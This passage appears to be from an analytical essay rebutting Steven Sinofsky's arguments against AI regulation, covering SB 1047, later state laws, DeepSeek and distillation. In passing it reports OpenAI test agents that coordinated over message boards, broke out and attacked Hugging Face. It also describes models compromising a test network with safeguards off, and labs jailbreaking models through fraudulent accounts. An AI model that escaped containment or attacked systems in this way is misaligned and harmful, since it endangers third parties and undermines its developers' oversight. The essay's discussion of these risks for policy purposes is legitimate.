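Sinofsky's comparison with the PC of 1990 is about what engineers can do. He cites Trustworthy Computing, a programme Microsoft launched in 2002 to make its products more secure. By then the PC was about 20 years old, and Microsoft was dealing with failures it had seen many times. He argues that if a law had required automatic security updates in 1990, the industry would have lacked the connections, testing tools and discipline to deliver them reliably. He compares rules for "Trustworthy AI" to arresting people for crimes they haven't committed yet.

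He is surely right that a law can't make engineers do what nobody knows how to do. A requirement that chatbots never state a falsehood would effectively ban chatbots. He would instead let people find out through the market where they can live with the flaws. That works well when the flaws harm the buyer, since somebody with a buggy spreadsheet can check the sums, but less well when they harm a stranger, such as the victim of a cyberattack.

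The PC's history includes many of these harms. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer (MalwareTech, *Machine Speed is a lie*, 2026). In January 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), Healey remembers an investment bank cutting itself off from the internet for a week because of it. Microsoft learned from two decades of failures, but those failures harmed its customers and many other people.

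Trustworthy Computing began 12 years after 1990, so the comparison also implies that AI would be ready for similar treatment around 2035 if it matured at the same pace as the PC. Microsoft is not waiting that long. Its *From capability to responsibility* (2026) calls for "deliberate and urgent action" to make sure that advanced AI strengthens security, although a company's voluntary work is not a law.

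Sinofsky's 2023 claim that AI had no products on the market, and therefore no problems, was doubtful then and is plainly false now. His law school essay mentions a compilation of just over 1,000 court cases in which a judge learned of material that AI had made up. He plays the number down by comparing it with about 65 million new cases a year, which gives one in 65,000 even if all the errors came in a single year. But most of those cases probably involve no AI-written brief, and the compilation leaves out errors that nobody noticed. He makes a better comparison when he says that most federal judges come across lawyers stretching the facts without AI at least once a year.

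Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that existing models are good enough to be useful to attackers. Some problems arise before a product reaches the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and that they had communicated with one another through message boards before they broke out.

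Sinofsky's own argument has changed. In the law school essay, he accepts that AI has risks and says the law already governs it, which differs from claiming there are no problems to regulate.

### Tools, people and Apple's puzzles

Sinofsky dismisses the idea that AI might destroy humanity. In 2023 he blamed Biden's safety rules on the "fantastical claims" of doomsayers. He regards AI as a tool, and titled a May 2025 essay *From Typewriters to Transformers: AI is Just the Next Tools Abstraction*. The following month, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Sinofsky (2025) wrote that "AI is not human" and that describing it in human terms had been bad for the field. He returned to the subject in August 2026 in *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*.

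Researchers have some evidence that the language matters. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms were common and becoming more so. They think these terms are often useful but worry that the assumptions behind them may limit research.

However, the usual arguments for existential risk depend on AI being very good at achieving goals that conflict with what people want, not on it resembling a person. A chess program beats almost everyone without any human desire to win. Calling AI a tool also does little to answer these arguments, because people can now give the tool a goal and leave it to work for hours.

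The June 2025 essay was about an Apple paper with the same title, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. Sinofsky called the paper "fantastic". The researchers studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models*, they gave models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 puzzles whose difficulty they could control, including the Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World. They compared the results with those of ordinary language models using the same amount of computing.

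Ordinary models did better on easy puzzles and reasoning models on medium ones, but both failed completely on hard ones. The reasoning models also failed to apply explicit algorithms consistently. As the puzzles got harder, they produced more reasoning up to a point and then less, even though they had room for more.

Critics blamed part of the collapse on the test. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the puzzle can get hard enough for models to reach their limit on output tokens, the pieces of text they write. He thought the paper got "way more attention than it warranted". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models,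 collected the best rebuttals and answered them. The token limit can't easily explain why models reasoned less while they still had tokens left, although their training might have discouraged very long answers.

Later models make the paper a poor guide to what AI can do. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar visual puzzles. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test and which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Apple's researchers had written that models couldn't follow algorithms reliably, but 16 months later, in October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT always takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as the computer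 scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

Models still have odd weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models did any task from Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of its employees. So Sinofsky is right that AI does not work like a human employee. But a system can be dangerous without being good at everything, and AI is very good at computer security.

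### Has AI changed computer security?

In *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*, Sinofsky argues that AI changes the speed and scale of security problems but not their nature. Some security experts agree. MalwareTech, whose author stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, complains that vendors present attacks at "machine speed" as new, when worms have spread without human help since 1988. The defences that stop such attacks are also old, and none requires AI. Healey expects AI to return security to an earlier period, when widespread software flaws caused more incidents than deceptive intrusions did.

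Findings from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 strongly support this view. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

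Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) predicted that AI hacking was "going to change everything". One of its examples is a US government contest in which seven teams' systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. The next year Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Mythos acquired its hacking skills through general improvement rather than special training, so other companies' models would probably acquire them too.

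The strongest evidence for this side is in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026. The institute tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both did original security research and compromised the network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to compromise the network.

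This weakens the comparison with worms. A worm repeats a method its author built in, while these models worked out for themselves how to get in. Skilled people have always been able to do that, so Sinofsky can still say the problem is the same kind as before. But very few people can do it, and none of them charges as little as $168. Governments often regulate because of speed and scale alone. They introduced driving licences and speed limits for cars, even though a car does much the same job as a horse.

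The two British findings are compatible. The National Cyber Security Centre described what attackers were doing that autumn, often with cheap open models, while the AI Security Institute measured what the best models could do with their safeguards off. If open models catch up with the best ones, attackers will be able to do what the Institute measured, and the Centre's reassuring finding may no longer hold.

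In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two models had beaten its hardest one. Microsoft, by comparison, had about 14 years between the Morris worm and Trustworthy Computing. Sinofsky could reply that detailed rules are pointless when the technology changes this fast, since a technical standard written in April would have been out of date by December. That is a good objection to a law that lists particular capabilities or defences, but a much weaker one to a law that makes developers test each new model and report what they find.

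## What does his case say about SB 1047, later laws and open models?

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models test them and report accidents. The legislature passed it in August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

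### What SB 1047 would have required

The final bill covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and if that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a new version of such a model if somebody fine-tuned it, or trained it further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The cost test partly addresses Sinofsky's complaint that fixed limits go out of date. If computing became ten times cheaper, a training run that once cost $100 million would cost $10 million and fall outside the bill. From 2027 a state agency could change the threshold for the number of operations, but the $100 million threshold would change only with inflation.

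A developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training, follow it, and publish a redacted copy;
- protect the model against theft, and be able to shut down its training and every copy under the developer's control;
- test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and not release it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
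- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. If a violation hurt somebody, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers and set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, as a podcast from the legal site Lawfare explains.

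Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face incident, in which its models chained together several previously unknown software flaws, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

Earlier drafts were stricter. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* describes one in which developers had to certify, before training began, that their models would not enable "hazardous capabilities". A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen developers, and any who misrepresented a model's capabilities could have gone to jail for perjury. Wiener removed the agency and the perjury penalty on 15 August 2024, following advice from the industry. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety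 with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases.

### a16z's letter

Sinofsky does not seem to have published anything on SB 1047, though he may have commented on it in passing. His firm campaigned hard against the bill. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes Casado, a general partner, as a particularly forceful opponent. On 2 August 2024 the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener a 14-page letter. Sinofsky didn't sign it, but several of its points match what he had written nine months earlier about Biden's order.

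| a16z (2024) on the draft bill | Sinofsky in 2023 on Biden's order | The final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary thresholds will soon catch startups | Fixed limits go out of date, as a 255-row limit on spreadsheets would have | Kept 10^26 operations and the $100 million test, and added a $10 million test for fine-tuning |
| The definition of AI may cover ordinary tools | The definition covers a 1981 spreadsheet | Kept a broad definition, but put the main duties on developers of covered models |
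| Existing law already prohibits the worst harms | Existing rules cover every use of AI | Still added duties for developers |
| Large companies have "armies of lawyers" and startups do not | Only the largest companies can deal with 29 departments | Exempted startups unless they trained or heavily fine-tuned a very expensive model |
| The bill favours closed models over open ones | Incumbents want to thwart open source | Limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls |

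Other objections were a16z's own, such as the perjury penalty and the claim that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states.

a16z's evidence about startups was weak. Wiener had told the firm that the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. The firm replied that startups' training costs "routinely exceed" that amount, but its evidence was that some startups had raised more than $100 million from investors. A company can raise that much without spending it all on the computing for one model.

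The firm also counted three existing models above the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and the three companies had trained these models from scratch.

a16z had a better case about the drafting. Wiener said that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, and the firm pointed out that the draft's wording went further. The final text fixed this. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) complained that opponents had misdescribed the shutdown duty, the perjury rule, the standard of safety and the range of developers affected.

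The letter creates a problem for Sinofsky's claim that existing law is enough. Wiener had argued that SB 1047 created no new liability for startups, partly because developers were already liable under existing law. a16z replied that this liability is "limited", since most software comes with a contract that stops customers from suing over purely financial losses. If a16z is right, existing law gives developers less reason to be careful than Sinofsky suggests. The criminal laws a16z cites don't fill this gap, because they are mainly aimed at the person who builds a weapon or launches an attack, and usually wouldn't apply to the developer of the model that helped. Arguing that developers *should* escape liability in such cases is different from arguing that the law already deals with the problem.

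### Did the large companies want it?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. If incumbents were using safety rules to keep out competitors, one would expect them to support a bill like this. Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, and a coalition of industry associations opposed it.

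Sinofsky could point to Anthropic as a large AI company that had influence over the bill. It asked for changes, Wiener made many of them, and the company then said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *In Support of SB 1047*. But the changes eased the bill's requirements for everyone it covered and added no burden on startups.

OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Kohler (2024) noted in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that whether a state should act at all was a large part of the debate. Perhaps OpenAI expected more influence in Washington. A simpler explanation is that the bill would have cost the largest developers money and exposed them to lawsuits. Meta had a further reason to oppose it, because Meta published the weights of its models and the final bill would still have required developers to take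 reasonable care over versions modified by other people, unless those people had done enough fine-tuning to become responsible themselves.

People in AI disagreed about the bill for reasons other than the size of their company. Aaronson supported it even though OpenAI, where he had worked, opposed it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also supported it. Wiener compared the dispute to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story* (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

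### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's veto message, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, resembles Sinofsky's reasoning in places. Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and objected that the bill selected models by size and cost regardless of how people used them. Under the bill, a large model doing routine work would face strict standards, while a small one making medical decisions might face none. Sinofsky also prefers laws that address how AI is used to laws that address the technology itself.

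But Newsom worried that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would therefore give the public a false sense of security. That is a reason to regulate more models. He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Sinofsky wants governments to regulate known problems, which means waiting for a new kind of harm to happen before regulating it. So the veto is poor evidence that Newsom shared Sinofsky's view of regulation.

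Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought Newsom exaggerated its burden. He wrote that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also called the requirements "not onerous".

### State laws since the veto

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out a framework for frontier models. Wiener then wrote a lighter bill, SB 53. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the Senate passed it 37 to 0 before it went to the Assembly. Newsom signed the bill, and since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

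New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

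The closest Sinofsky comes to commenting on state rules is sharing a July 2026 essay in which the economist John Cochrane argues against an AI order by Newsom. Sinofsky may not agree with every argument in the essay, including Cochrane's comparison with the steam engine. Cochrane is also sceptical of other calls for action. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, he discusses a letter calling on governments to prepare for AI's economic effects, and the host asks whether politicians can steer a new technology without protecting the largest companies.

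The three laws avoid several of Sinofsky's objections to Biden's order. Elected legislators debated them in public, which is the process he wanted, although he had Congress in mind. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a report, so the New York law does little to shut out startups. Duplication would be a better objection, since a developer may have to report the same accident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. But that is at least as good a reason to pass a single federal law as to have no law.

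### Europe's Digital Markets Act

Sinofsky has written at length about European regulation, though mostly about competition. In *215. Building Under Regulation* (January 2024), he attacks the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers". Apple had just published its plans to comply, which included allowing other companies' app stores on iPhones in the EU.

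Sinofsky argues that people buy iPhones because Apple controls them tightly, and that anyone who wants a more open phone can buy one with Google's Android, which has over 70% of the world market. He compares the EU to an executive who is shown two incompatible designs and asks for a third that combines the best of both. For example, the EU's law lets Apple offer certain protections against harmful outside apps but not turn them on by default. He objects that a system is secure only if it is secure by default.

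He connects this to AI in one remark, calling the precautionary principle "the primary driver of AI regulation these days". He also writes that regulation "should be rooted in harm". There he was referring to Apple's App Store rules, which he thought had not been proven harmful because Apple had won on nearly every claim when the games company Epic sued it in the United States.

Sinofsky opposes the Digital Markets Act even though it is close to the opposite of regulatory capture, since it burdens only giant companies and is meant to help smaller competitors. So he probably wouldn't support a precautionary AI law even if it exempted every startup. Some defenders of open models, however, see regulators as possible allies. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* notes that antitrust regulators were taking an interest in OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests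 this could lead to measures that help more open companies.

### Why he thought DeepSeek was inevitable

Sinofsky expects cheaper technology to do much of what others want from antitrust law. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American models at reasoning. In *228. DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why*, Sinofsky argued that a startup or a group outside the American centre of AI was bound to do this.

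Sinofsky distinguishes two approaches to computing: "scaling up", or making one expensive system bigger, and "scaling out", or replacing it with many small, cheap ones. PCs replaced mainframes by scaling out. His best example is AT&T, which told Microsoft that the internet's technologies were toys and that the way to build an "information superhighway" was to add equipment to the telephone network. Cisco, a much smaller company, then supplied what was missing using the internet's own technology.

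He thought Google, Meta and OpenAI were making AT&T's mistake by spending enormous sums on ever larger models when customers expect computing to get cheaper. DeepSeek was better supplied with engineers than with data centres, so it looked for a cheaper method. He concluded that core technologies become "free / commodities", and that this happens sooner each time. He admitted that "this is all confirmation bias for me".

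The essay holds up fairly well on open models, which have stayed close behind the best closed ones, but less well on scaling, since the large American companies have kept spending and still make the most capable models.

DeepSeek also strengthens the case against SB 1047's thresholds. The page for the February podcast *DeepSeek* (Sinofsky and Casado, 2025) gives an "alleged" cost of $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, not earlier research. The run used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. Less than four months after Newsom warned about smaller models, one of the world's best models would have fallen outside SB 1047 on both cost and compute.

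If powerful models become cheap, more people can misuse them, and a law whose thresholds cover only a few rich companies will miss most of the risk. Sinofsky takes this as a reason not to regulate models, while somebody who expects catastrophic misuse could take it as a reason to act before the technology spreads.

### Distillation

A company can distil a rival's model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. The company never sees the rival's weights. AI companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

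In a memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American frontier models. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memo is a sign of American unease about China's open models. On 22 July, Kratsios said the government had information that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale.

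Sinofsky responded the next day in *Hardcore Software* with *Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is*. He called the recent attempts at government intervention "short-sighted" and the arguments for them "technically weak".

Others have given reasons to agree with him. LawAI argues that distillation isn't theft, because the distiller doesn't break into anything or copy any code, and copyright doesn't protect what it learns. Interconnects accepts that some Chinese labs are hacking or jailbreaking to get better data, and that stopping them is important. But it calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" that could discredit a technique researchers and businesses need.

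The case for intervention rests on the scale and the deception. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is at most about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy customer might have as many, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect. Anthropic warned that these campaigns would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview model sooner.

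Just Security recommends that the government respond in stages, using "established legal authorities". Sinofsky's principles allow some of this. If the law should punish misconduct and leave the technology alone, the government can act against people who open thousands of fake accounts and still leave distillation unrestricted.

Distillation also complicates his account of DeepSeek. If Chinese companies make cheap models partly by copying the answers of expensive ones, then scaling out depends on someone else paying to scale up first. Copying would still make AI a commodity, but it might also give companies less reason to pay for the next advance.

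### Models that nobody can recall

The strongest reply to Sinofsky's case for open models is that their release is permanent. Anthropic could withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. One Chinese open-weight model was about as powerful as a model that Washington was restricting, and Palladium describes its release as "a stunning blow" to American AI regulation.

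Ordinary open-source software has a milder version of this problem. Its developers can't recall a faulty version, but they can publish a fix, and most users want to install it. Someone using a model to attack a hospital has no reason to install a safer one. So the good record of open-source software that Sinofsky relies on is weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

Sinofsky has a reasonable answer for most releases. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, stopping an American company from publishing its own protects nobody and leaves startups dependent on Chinese technology. a16z adds that outsiders can examine open models more easily. This answer doesn't cover the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because nobody can yet download that ability elsewhere. Requiring developers to test for such abilities before publishing the weights would still allow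 most open releases, though an American rule would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.
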